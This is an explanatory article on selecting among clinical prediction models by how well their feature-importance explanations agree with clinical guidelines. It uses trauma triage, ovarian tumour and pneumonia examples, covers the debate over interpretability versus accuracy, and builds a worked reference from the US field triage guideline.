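# Choosing among clinical prediction models by how well their explanations agree with clinical guidelines

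## What it means to compare a model's explanations with a guideline

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later outcome. Developers often train several models for the same task and choose one, usually by predictive performance alone. A newer proposal is to also examine which facts each model's predictions depend on, and to prefer the model whose facts better match those that clinical guidelines treat as important. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Kamal, Talbert and colleagues, 2026) presents MEDAL, a selection framework based on this idea.

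### Prediction models and how developers compare them

Some models are diagnostic and estimate whether a condition is present now. Others are prognostic and estimate what will happen later, as the PREDICT model does for survival after early breast cancer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, though clinicians routinely use very few prediction models of any kind. A single project can also produce several candidates. *Enhancing trauma triage in low resource settings* compares the performance of four kinds of model trained on the records of 4,109 trauma patients at a rural hospital in Uganda.

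In an invented example from the same field, a hospital wants to predict, as injured patients arrive, which of them will need emergency surgery or intensive care. Its analysts train two candidate models on the same records. The vital-signs model relies mainly on systolic blood pressure and level of consciousness. The station model relies mainly on which ambulance station brought the patient, and hardly uses blood pressure. The station can help predict this need because one station is beside a motorway and its crews bring in most of the patients from high-speed crashes. The analysts have only the models' predictions and do not yet know what either model relies on.

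Analysts cannot judge the models on the patients they used for training, because a model may have fitted chance patterns in those records, which is called overfitting. Collins and colleagues showed this with data from a trauma trial, using four clinical predictors and ten that were pure noise. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model trained on all the data scored 0.815, while models trained and tested on the same small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1. Analysts therefore test on held-out patients, whose records were not used in training. Collins and colleagues advise against a single random split in most cases, because it leaves too few patients for both training and testing. They prefer methods that repeat the fitting on many resampled versions of the data. These approaches are all internal validation, because the patients come from the same source. External validation means testing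 on patients from another place or time.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, which experts often recommend for choosing more extensive surgery, ADNEX classified 578 women as high-risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, and 316 as low-risk, of whom 20 had one.

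Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, here 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model correctly identifies, here 414 out of 434, or 95%. Accuracy gives the same weight to a missed cancer and a needless operation, and it makes a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. If one injured patient in twenty needs emergency surgery, a model that flags nobody is 95% accurate and has a sensitivity of zero.

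The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Calculating it requires no risk threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1; ADNEX scored 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

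The AUROC does not measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the outcome. ADNEX underestimated the risk of malignancy, as the data contained 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Net benefit also accounts for the harm of errors. A 10% threshold implies that clinicians accept up to nine needless extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a true detection. The net benefit of ADNEX is therefore (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for operating extensively on every woman.

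Suppose the vital-signs model and the station model both reach an AUROC of 0.85 and are about equally well calibrated. Such near-ties occur in real projects. In *Explainable AI-Assisted Triage in Emergency Departments Using Multi-Modal Clinical Data*, the two best triage models had AUROCs of 95.3% and 95.6%. These figures measure how good the predictions are, but we can't tell from them what the predictions depend on.

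### Kinds of explanation

An explanation presents some part of how a model reasons, works or behaves in terms that people can understand. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, uses roughly this definition. It separates local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. An explainer is a method that produces explanations. Many explainers report feature importance, a number for how much each input contributed.

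Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived SHAP, a local explainer, from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the gap between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features, by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose the vital-signs model predicts a 10% risk on average and 45% for one man. The expected prediction would be 25% if only his blood pressure were known and 20% if only his level of consciousness were known. Blood pressure adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 20. Consciousness adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values sum to the 35-point gap between his prediction and the average. With many features, there are too many combinations to compute, so software has to approximate the values.

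*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which is also a local method. LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

Permutation importance is global. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each patient receives another patient's value, and measures how far the model's performance falls. If shuffling the ambulance stations takes the station model's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.60, the importance of the station is 0.25. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a ratio instead. A value of 2 means that the model's error doubles when the feature is shuffled, and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. When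 two features are closely correlated, a model can recover much of the shuffled one from the other, according to the *Permutation feature importance* guide for scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure might therefore both look unimportant in a model that needs one of them.

Tree-based models, such as random forests, sort patients by a series of questions about their features. Impurity-based importance adds up how much the questions about one feature reduce the mixture of outcomes within the resulting groups. It is quick to compute but prone to favouring features with many categories. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* found that forests still gave more importance to features with more categories in simulations where no feature carried any information. This bias matters in the trauma case because the list of ambulance stations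 has forty categories. In scikit-learn's example *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a column of random numbers ranked among the most important features for predicting who survived the Titanic, although its permutation importance on held-out passengers was close to zero.

Another form of explanation is a set of extracted rules, such as "if the motorway station brought the patient and the patient is over 60, then high risk". Rules can describe one decision or the whole model. One way to extract them is to record the model's predictions for many patients and search for a short set of rules that reproduces those predictions. Other methods work through the units inside a neural network one by one. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) distinguishes the rules' accuracy, or how often they match the true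 outcomes, from their fidelity, or how often they match the model.

A local explanation may not reveal a problem with the model as a whole. For a patient brought in by a quiet rural station, the station model's explanation might put age at the top because her station barely changed the estimate. A doctor who read only that explanation would not suspect a problem. To judge a whole model from local explanations, analysts have to pool many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues combined the weights across cases and then picked a small, varied set of cases for a person to read.

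They also tested whether explanations could help people choose between models. Two models sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts and the second 88.6%, but on newly collected web pages the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first model had relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Most of the crowd workers who saw the two models' explanations side by side chose the second, judging by their own basic knowledge of religion. For a clinical model, a guideline can replace that personal judgement with a written standard.

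### Guidelines and their grades

*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) defines guidelines as statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care, informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Medical societies and health authorities usually convene the panels that write them. For the *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain and sciatica, a task force met online seven times, used a 60% vote to settle disagreements that discussion did not resolve, and sent the result to independent experts for review.

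Many panels grade their work with a system called GRADE, which attaches two labels to a recommendation. Certainty of evidence is rated from high to very low and describes how close the estimated effect of a treatment is likely to be to the true effect. Panels lower it when, for instance, the studies are at risk of bias or contradict each other. Strength of recommendation is either strong or conditional, and the wording often shows which. In the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, "clinicians should" marks a strong recommendation and "clinicians can consider" a conditional one. *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies* notes that a strong recommendation may rest on weak evidence if the measure is cheap and has little risk and a clear benefit.

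Suppose the hospital's trauma guideline strongly recommends calling the full trauma team when systolic pressure falls below 90 or the patient is barely responsive, and doesn't mention ambulance stations. The vital-signs model clearly fits it better. This comparison needs some caution, because a guideline panel advises on what to do, whereas a prediction model estimates what will happen. A fact can predict an outcome well even if no panel had reason to mention it. The Institute of Medicine also did not intend guidelines to dictate a single approach for every patient.

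### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Two explainers might describe the same prediction of the station model differently. One lists blood pressure and consciousness at the top, and the other lists the ambulance station, which is what the model used. A trauma surgeon would find the first list plausible, but it is unfaithful. The second is faithful, but the surgeon would find it implausible.

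Even a respected explainer can credit a feature that hardly affects the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the prediction one would expect given the features known so far. Patients from the motorway station tend to arrive with low blood pressure, so if we knew only that a patient's blood pressure was low, we would correctly expect the station model to predict a high risk. Blood pressure therefore receives part of the credit, even though changing it in the patient's record would hardly change the prediction.

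An odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explainer, and Nauta and colleagues stress that one cannot tell which by eye. This practice is still common. Of the 312 papers introducing explainers that they reviewed, one in three offered only anecdotal examples as evidence. Comparing explanations with a guideline has the same weakness, because it is also a test of plausibility, though a more disciplined one. An unfaithful explainer could give the station model a high score, so the explainer's faithfulness has to be checked before the model is scored.

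### The steps in order

1. Shortlist by performance. The analysts compare all candidate models on held-out patients and keep those whose discrimination, calibration and net benefit are good enough and too close to separate. The vital-signs model and the station model both survive.

2. Write the guideline reference. Clinicians and analysts rewrite the guideline as ranked features, directions of effect (lower blood pressure, higher risk) or rules. It is safest to do this before anyone has seen the explanations, so that nobody can bend the reference towards a favourite model.

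3. Obtain explanations and check them. The analysts run the same explainer on each shortlisted model and test whether the results describe the model, for example by altering a supposedly important feature and watching whether the predictions change.

4. Score agreement. They calculate explanation agreement, a number for how closely each model's explanations match the guideline reference.

5. Decide. The hospital weighs agreement against whatever differences in performance remain and records its reasons. If the station model had caught noticeably more of the severe injuries, this step would be harder.

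6. Test the choice. The analysts run the chosen model on patients from another hospital or a later year. If the ambulance service redraws its districts in the meantime, the station model's predictions should deteriorate and the vital-signs model's should hold up, and this step would show whether they do.

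## Why accuracy alone may not settle the choice

The case for a second criterion is an argument in five steps:

1. Several models often perform so similarly that test data cannot separate them.
2. Models that tie can rely on different facts about the patient.
3. The difference matters when the patients or the hospital change.
4. Guidelines contain knowledge about those facts that the test records lack.
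5. Agreement with guidelines should therefore help decide between tied models.

Experiments support the claims about ties in accuracy and about what models rely on. The claims about changing hospitals and about guidelines depend more on individual cases and reasoning. Some philosophers argue that medicine should put accuracy first and worry much less about how a model reaches its predictions.

### How often models tie

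Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for models whose performance is too close to tell apart. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The number of test patients affects how small a difference can be detected. Suppose the vital-signs model correctly classifies 340 of 400 held-out patients, or 85%. With so few patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 88%. If another model classifies 348 correctly, or 87%, its higher score could easily be due to luck.

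In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how common such ties are in medical imaging. They trained 1,500 neural networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, X-rays and optical coherence tomography scans, with 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design. Each set of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer.

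The team compared each model with the most accurate one in its group of 50. They calculated how much less accurate a model would have to be for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. All but two of the models fell within that margin. In one group, which worked on breast ultrasounds, even accuracy differences of up to 16% were not significant. Developers normally pick the model with the best score on a validation set, but those scores predicted performance on the test set poorly. The models whose settings the team had tuned did not stand out either.

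Two models may differ in accuracy even when a test fails to separate them. With ten times as many test images, we would probably see a difference between some of the tied models. But a hospital with a few hundred held-out patients has to choose with the data it has.

Models that tied on average still disagreed about individual patients. Lockfisch and colleagues counted the images on which the 50 models did not all give the same diagnosis. The share ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. A single dissenting model was enough for an image to be counted, so two models drawn at random disagree less often than these figures suggest. For well-calibrated groups of networks, the rate of disagreement is roughly the error rate, so two models that are each 85% accurate should disagree on about 15% of patients, which is still a lot of patients whose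 diagnosis depends on a random starting number.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why more careful selection does not remove the problem. If two models have exactly the same expected error, each will come out ahead on equally many random splits of the validation data. A rule that always picks the same model therefore contradicts half of the splits, while a rule that follows the splits keeps switching between models. The proof assumes an exact tie, but real candidates usually differ a little, and testing on enough patients would show which is better.

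### What tied models rely on

Lockfisch and colleagues compared predictions, not explanations, so their results do not show whether the tied models relied on different parts of the image. Kamal and colleagues compared explanations using MEDAL (Multidimensional Evaluation of Diagnostic Algorithms and Learning), a framework that borrows its measures from research on model compression, in which engineers shrink a large model to save computing power. Engineers usually check that the small model is about as accurate as the large one, but Kamal and Talbert (2025) object in *Downsized and Compromised?* that this check overlooks whether the small model still works in the same way. The same question arises for any two models of similar accuracy. MEDAL addresses it by comparing two sets of explanations with cosine similarity, correlation and top-k permutation tests.

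Kamal and colleagues used a large trauma triage dataset to compare two kinds of model made of decision trees. A random forest grows many trees independently and combines their predictions, while XGBoost grows them one after another, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Each kind of model kept largely the same explanations when the researchers altered the training data. The two kinds had similar accuracy, but their underlying logic differed.

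The stability check matters because the difference between the random forest and XGBoost could have been due to chance. If altering a few records had always changed the random forest's explanations, that difference would have meant very little. Since both models' explanations were stable, the difference probably reflects something lasting about the two kinds of model. The explanations could still be unfaithful, because an explainer can misdescribe a model in the same way every time.

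The comparison with guidelines is only a proposal. Kamal and colleagues recommend filtering models by performance and then choosing among those that pass by their "logical alignment with clinical guidelines". They compare XGBoost and the random forest with each other but report no guideline score for either, so their results give a trauma centre no reason to prefer one over the other. They also write that the procedure ensures deployed models are "explanatorily dependable", which goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

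A model can also make a correct prediction while overlooking critical symptoms, as Sonna and Grastien (2026) warn in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*. In the trauma example, a barely responsive man arrives from the motorway station with a systolic pressure of 75. Both models correctly classify him as high-risk, so their predictions count equally towards accuracy, but the station model would have given nearly the same estimate if his blood pressure had been normal.

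### When patients or hospitals change

Suppose 30% of patients from the motorway station need emergency surgery or intensive care, compared with 5% from the other stations. The station model learns these rates. The ambulance service then reassigns the motorway calls to another station. The model still assigns a high risk to patients from the original station, although only 5% of them now need such care, and a low risk to the crash victims. The vital-signs model loses less accuracy because a systolic pressure of 75 is dangerous whichever crew brings the patient in.

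A model can fail in a new hospital even when it relies on the right facts. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, however, it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. The model may well have relied on the right parts of the retina, in which case comparing its explanations with a guideline would not have revealed the problem. Blackman and Veerapen add that a model with a sensible explanation can still be wrong. They would rather have developers disclose what data they trained on, so clinicians can check whether their own patients resemble those in the data.

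A high agreement score therefore gives some protection against a shortcut like the ambulance station, and none against bad lighting or a broken scanner.

### The asthma case

The best-known example of a model relying on a fact in the wrong way comes from a 1990s project, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015. The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One model, which produced readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had received aggressive intensive care, which had kept many of them alive. The project also had a more accurate neural network, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and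 others like it that nobody could see.

Test accuracy could not reveal the fault. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. Doctors send all 100 to intensive care, and five (5%) die. Of the other 900, 99 (11%) die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk and everyone else 11% is well calibrated on these records. It will also do well on held-out patients, because the same doctors treated them in the same way.

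Now suppose that 20 of the 100 would have died without intensive care. A model that gave asthma patients a 20% risk would be much safer for deciding whom to admit. But on the held-out records it would predict 20 deaths for every five that occurred, so it would look poorly calibrated and the usual tests would favour the dangerous model.

This complicates the argument for a second criterion. Guideline agreement is meant to decide between models that perform equally well, but here the faulty model performs better. Both models might still make the shortlist, because only a tenth of the patients have asthma. If the safer model did not, the hospital would discard it before anyone had looked at an explanation.

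The philosopher London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disputes that the model was biased. He says critics assume that it should have estimated the risk of death independently of current medical practice. The model estimated the risk under standard care, which is what the records showed. He adds that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care if the data had included more about each patient's treatment.

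He is right that the model predicted something other than what the hospital needed to know. His remedy works only if some asthma patients in the records went without intensive care. If doctors sent all of them to intensive care, as in the example above, the records could not show what would have happened without it, however detailed they were about treatment. That knowledge has to come from a doctor or a guideline.

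A guideline might not have supplied this knowledge about asthma. CURB-65, a widely used score for the severity of pneumonia, counts confusion, blood urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age, but not asthma. A reference built from that score alone would not contradict the asthma rule, so a clinician would have to add asthma by hand.

The case also shows a limit of choosing among candidates. The misleading pattern was in the data, so every model that fitted the data well was likely to learn it. If all the candidates treat asthma as protective, choosing the one that agrees best with the guideline will not remove the fault. Comparing the candidates' predictions would not expose it either, since they would all agree. Lockfisch and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own study, where the models consistently misclassified some images, so comparing models could not flag them.

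### What guidelines add to the test records

Test records also include few cases of rare emergencies. If four of 400 held-out patients have a particular life-threatening injury, a model that ignores the injury loses at most one percentage point of accuracy, which is too little to notice. *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Virginia Tech, 2025) reports that machine learning models in healthcare often fail to respond appropriately to life-threatening conditions. A guideline panel can draw on studies of thousands of patients with an injury that is rare at any one hospital.

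Suppose analysts want to know which of two models will do better at the next hospital. The odds after testing equal the odds before testing multiplied by the weight of the test evidence. If the guideline leads the analysts to think that the vital-signs model is three times as likely as the station model to do better, and the test results then favour the station model by a factor of 1.2, the final odds are 3 / 1.2, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the vital-signs model. When two models nearly tie on the test, the factor is close to 1, so the final odds depend almost entirely on what the analysts believed beforehand. The starting odds are the weak point, because they are invented here and a real hospital would have to guess them too.

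Guidelines also vary in how much evidence supports them. Blackman and Veerapen report that about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They call guidelines black boxes that doctors use alongside everything else they know about a patient, and they think doctors could use an unexplained model the same way. The comparison is a little unfair to guidelines, since a panel that grades its evidence tells doctors which recommendations are mostly opinion. But the comparison still weakens the case for using guidelines to judge models, because a model that departs from an opinion-based recommendation may have picked up a real pattern that the panel missed.

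### The case for putting accuracy first

London's argument starts from how little medicine knows about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. On this view, a doctor who refuses a well-tested model because nobody can explain it holds the model to a higher standard than many drugs.

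He also argues that plausible reasons have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false. A guideline written when surgeons still held the theory would probably have endorsed it, and a model that predicted recurrence from the amount of tissue removed would have scored well for agreeing with that guideline.

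Choosing a less sensitive model can also lead to more deaths. Among 1,000 severely injured patients, a model with 95% sensitivity misses 50 and a model with 93% misses 70. A hospital that prefers the less sensitive model for its explanations needs some assurance that other benefits will make up for the 20 additional patients missed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no such assurance.

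*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that doctors may believe the results of a model nobody fully understands if they have good evidence that the process behind those results is reliable. Such evidence can come from validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge, none of which requires doctors to see inside the model. But Durán and Jongsma accept that a trustworthy result is not enough to determine how a doctor should act, and that some ethical concerns remain.

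This account counts expert knowledge as a source of evidence, so guideline agreement could have a place in it. Before accepting it as evidence, a reliabilist would want a record showing that models with higher agreement turn out to be more reliable.

### Replies to the accuracy-first view

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, concede that the examples of aspirin and lithium rule out a complete ban on opaque models. But they do not show that doctors should be indifferent between an opaque model and one they can understand.

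Hatherley and colleagues' main objection to choosing models by accuracy alone is that accurate predictions don't make patients healthier unless someone acts on them. For example, if an opaque model flags 95 of 100 severe injuries but doctors act on only 70% of its alarms, about 67 patients benefit. If an interpretable model flags 90 and doctors act on 80% of its alarms, 72 benefit. Hatherley and colleagues argue that if clinicians avoid opaque models, developers have reason to build interpretable ones, even if the clinicians are acting only on prejudice. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists said that a tool for pointing out suspicious areas need not be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those areas anyway.

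The example depends on doctors responding better to the model they understand, and they may not. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, which can mislead them. If an explanation makes doctors act on more false alarms as well as more true ones, part of the benefit disappears.

Hatherley and colleagues also defend models that people can understand directly. They say methods that explain a black box afterwards only approximate it and leave out much of what it does. Different readers need different explanations too, a difficulty the MEDAL group has met in its own work. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying the Challenges of Automatic Generation*, Talbert, Talbert and colleagues (2026) assessed a first attempt to turn LIME's output into language that paramedics could use in trauma triage, and found several high-priority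 problems still to fix.

One of their criticisms rests on the difference between an explanation, which describes how a model reached a judgement, and a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. Learning that the station model relied on the ambulance station explains its prediction but doesn't show whether relying on it was sensible. Comparing the explanation with a guideline is an attempt to find that out.

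Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They mostly side with those who put accuracy first, partly because the best explainable model cannot outperform the best model overall, so requiring explainability can only lower performance or leave it unchanged. The same is true of requiring a minimum agreement score. The argument does not apply in the same way to using agreement as a tie-break, because analysts do that only after looking for the best performance they can find.

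### Whether agreement should break the tie

This distinction greatly weakens the "lethal prejudice" charge. A hospital that uses guideline agreement only to choose among tied models gives up no accuracy that its tests can detect, though models that tie on 400 patients could still differ by two or three percentage points. Choosing the model with the slightly higher score also risks picking the less accurate one, as the weak link between validation and test scores in the imaging study suggests.

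Developers already choose between models on grounds other than performance. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (2025) describes a choice among decision trees that recommend which replacement heart valve a patient should receive. The developers distinguished some of the best-performing trees "only through a clinical approach". The tree they chose had an estimated improvement of 21.5% over past practice, and the other two finalists had similar estimates. The three trees also recommended the same treatment for most patients, so using clinical judgement to choose between them sacrificed little performance and affected relatively few recommendations.

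*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) favours a different second criterion. It advises developers to start with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's data into a probability, because that method is interpretable and stable. They should move to machine learning only if it brings meaningful improvements on several measures, especially clinical usefulness. Applying this rule takes much less work because it needs no guideline reference or explainer.

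Another option is to measure performance better. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues that accuracy and AUROC neglect calibration, changes in the patient population and the unequal harm of different errors, and proposes a way of selecting models that accounts for them. Some models that appear tied would score differently under such a measure. Lockfisch and colleagues also recommend something other than explanations, namely more accurate models, and ensembles, which combine several models and refer a case to an expert when the models disagree. When a larger network raised accuracy on OCT scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, the share of scans on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. Agreement barely changed where the larger network was no more accurate.

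These alternatives work well against random disagreement between models. They work less well against a shortcut such as the ambulance station or a pattern such as the asthma rule, because every model may share it and it improves scores on tests at the same hospital. Testing on patients from another hospital would expose the station model's shortcut, so a team that has their records should use them. Guideline agreement is most useful to a team without such records.

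Agreement scores can also be effectively tied, because a small difference between them may be due to chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, retraining a model might swap systolic and diastolic blood pressure in its ranking, which would change its agreement with a guideline that names only systolic pressure. Before treating a difference in agreement as real, analysts can retrain each candidate several times on slightly altered data, much as Kamal and colleagues did, and see how much the score varies by chance.

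## Turning a clinical guideline into a reference for comparison

A guideline reference is a table with one row per variable. Its columns record whether the variable appears in the guideline, in which direction its values become dangerous, the threshold, how much the variable matters and how good the evidence is. To make one, a team chooses a guideline, lists its variables, finds them in the data, fills in the columns and marks what is missing from the guideline. Two clinicians do this separately and compare their versions. The US field triage guideline is a good one to practise on because its panel published figures for many of its criteria.

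### Choosing the guideline

In field triage, an ambulance crew decides at the scene which hospital an injured patient should go to. The current guideline is the American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients 2021* (2021). *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the guideline panel's reasons for each criterion.

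The guideline and the model should concern the same outcome, the same patients and the same moment of care. The invented hospital's models don't match the guideline's moment of care, because they make their predictions as patients arrive, and Newgard and colleagues write that the guideline is not meant to guide trauma team responses inside a hospital. The guideline also excludes mass casualty events and patients for whom full resuscitation is not appropriate. So suppose instead that the local ambulance service retrains the vital-signs model and the station model to make the prediction at the scene, from what the crew records there.

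The outcome also needs care, because researchers define "serious injury" in several ways. Some use an Injury Severity Score of 16 or more, which measures anatomical damage. Others count deaths in hospital, or patients who needed critical resources such as a transfusion or certain operations. The panel accepted all of these. *Enhancing Performance of the National Field Triage Guidelines Using Machine Learning*, by Chen, Qin and colleagues, used data in which about 18% of patients were seriously injured according to the severity score and 29% according to the use of critical resources. Intubation counts as a critical resource, so it may be reasonable for a model trained on that outcome to rely more on breathing problems.

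### Listing the criteria and finding them in the data

The guideline has 32 criteria in two tiers, red and yellow. A patient who meets any red criterion should go to the highest-level trauma centre in the region. A patient who meets only yellow criteria should preferably go to a trauma centre, though not necessarily the highest-level one.

- **Red, injuries:** penetrating injuries to the head, neck, torso or upper limb segments; skull deformity or suspected skull fracture; suspected spinal injury with new loss of movement or feeling; an unstable or deformed chest wall; suspected pelvic fracture; suspected fractures of two or more upper long bones; a crushed, degloved, mangled or pulseless limb; amputation above the wrist or ankle; bleeding that needs a tourniquet or continuous pressure.
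- **Red, mental status and vital signs:** eight criteria, set out in the table below.
- **Yellow, how the injury happened:** ejection from a car; a crushed passenger compartment or a trapped patient; a death in the same vehicle; a child under ten without a proper restraint; vehicle sensor data that suggest severe injury; a rider thrown from a motorcycle or horse; a pedestrian or cyclist thrown or run over; a fall of more than 10 feet.
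- **Yellow, crew judgement:** a low fall with a significant blow to the head in a young child or older adult; anticoagulant use; suspected child abuse; special healthcare needs; pregnancy beyond 20 weeks; burns with other injuries; any other concern of the crew.

The next step is to find each criterion in the records. NEMSIS's *Trauma Triage Criteria (High Risk for Serious Injury)* (2023) matches the 2021 criteria to the codes that US ambulance services used for the 2011 edition. Seven of the 32 criteria have no earlier code, including the tourniquet criterion and the inability to follow commands. The three age-specific limits for blood pressure all correspond to one old code, "below 90". An older record would not have that code for a 70-year-old woman with a pressure of 105, although she now meets a red criterion. Analysts should therefore use the measured pressures instead of the code.

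Some criteria cannot be recovered this way. Chen and colleagues built their model from 16 variables that the guideline recommends and the US trauma registry records: age, seven vital signs and eight injury patterns. These do not include bleeding that needs a tourniquet. The reference should mark that criterion "no data", so that no model loses points for leaving out a variable it was not given. Criteria that are recorded inconsistently pose a milder version of the same problem. *Limitations of Blood Pressure Measurements in Pediatric Trauma Patients During Field Triage* describes how hard it is for crews to get accurate readings from children, so there may be few measurements for the blood pressure criterion for young children.

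### Recording direction, threshold and importance

The panel judged importance partly by AUROC, calling an effect large at 0.80 or above, moderate from 0.70 to 0.79 and small from 0.60 to 0.69. The last column below applies those bands to the figures Newgard and colleagues report for identifying serious injury.

| Red criterion | Age | Dangerous direction | Reported accuracy | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
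| Cannot follow commands (motor score below 6) | All | Lower | AUROC 0.8–0.9 | Large |
| Heart rate above systolic pressure | 10 and over | Higher heart rate relative to pressure | Sensitivity 37%, specificity 85%, AUROC 0.72 | Moderate |
| Breathing rate below 10 or above 29 | All | Both extremes | Sensitivity 13%, specificity 96%, AUROC 0.70 | Moderate |
| Systolic pressure below 90 | 10–64 | Lower | Sensitivity 19%, specificity 95%, AUROC 0.67 | Small |
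| Oxygen saturation below 90% on room air | All | Lower | AUROC 0.59–0.76 | Negligible to moderate |
| Systolic pressure below 110 | 65 and over | Lower | Sensitivity 13–29%, specificity 83–93% | Unclear |
| Respiratory distress or need for support | All | Present | Sensitivity 8–53%, specificity 61–100% | Unclear |
| Systolic pressure below 70 plus twice the age | 0–9 | Lower | Predicted death in two studies | Unclear |

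For some measurements, the reference needs more than a single direction of risk. If it recorded only that a higher breathing rate is riskier, a model that correctly treated very slow breathing as dangerous would score lower. Blood pressure needs a different threshold for each age group. For a four-year-old, the threshold is 70 + 2 × 4, or 78.

The bands are safer than an exact ranking because the order of the criteria can depend on the statistic. The panel also used the positive likelihood ratio, which is the share of seriously injured patients who meet a criterion divided by the share of other patients who meet it. This ratio is 3.8 (19% / 5%) for systolic pressure below 90, about 3.3 for breathing rate, and about 2.5 for heart rate above systolic pressure. AUROC ranks these three criteria in the opposite order, so with an exact ranking, how well a model agreed with the reference would depend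 partly on which statistic was used.

Rare criteria cause a bigger problem. An amputation alone is enough to send a patient to the highest-level centre, but only 832 of the 672,309 patients (0.12%) in Chen and colleagues' training data had one. Shuffling that column changes at most about a quarter of one percent of the records, so its permutation importance will be close to zero in any model, even an excellent one. The reference should therefore record separately how much a criterion matters for a patient who meets it and how much it matters across all patients. Analysts can check rare criteria in local explanations for the patients who meet them.

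### Marking what the guideline does not mention

The ambulance records also contain the patient's sex, the time of day and the ambulance station, none of which is a criterion. A model that uses a variable outside the guideline is not necessarily wrong. The panel left out a version of the heart rate criterion adjusted for children's ages because crews would find it cumbersome to calculate, although studies had used it to predict serious injury and a computer could calculate it easily. Newgard and colleagues also call blood lactate and exhaled carbon dioxide promising measures that need more research and technology, so a model that used either might be ahead of the guideline.

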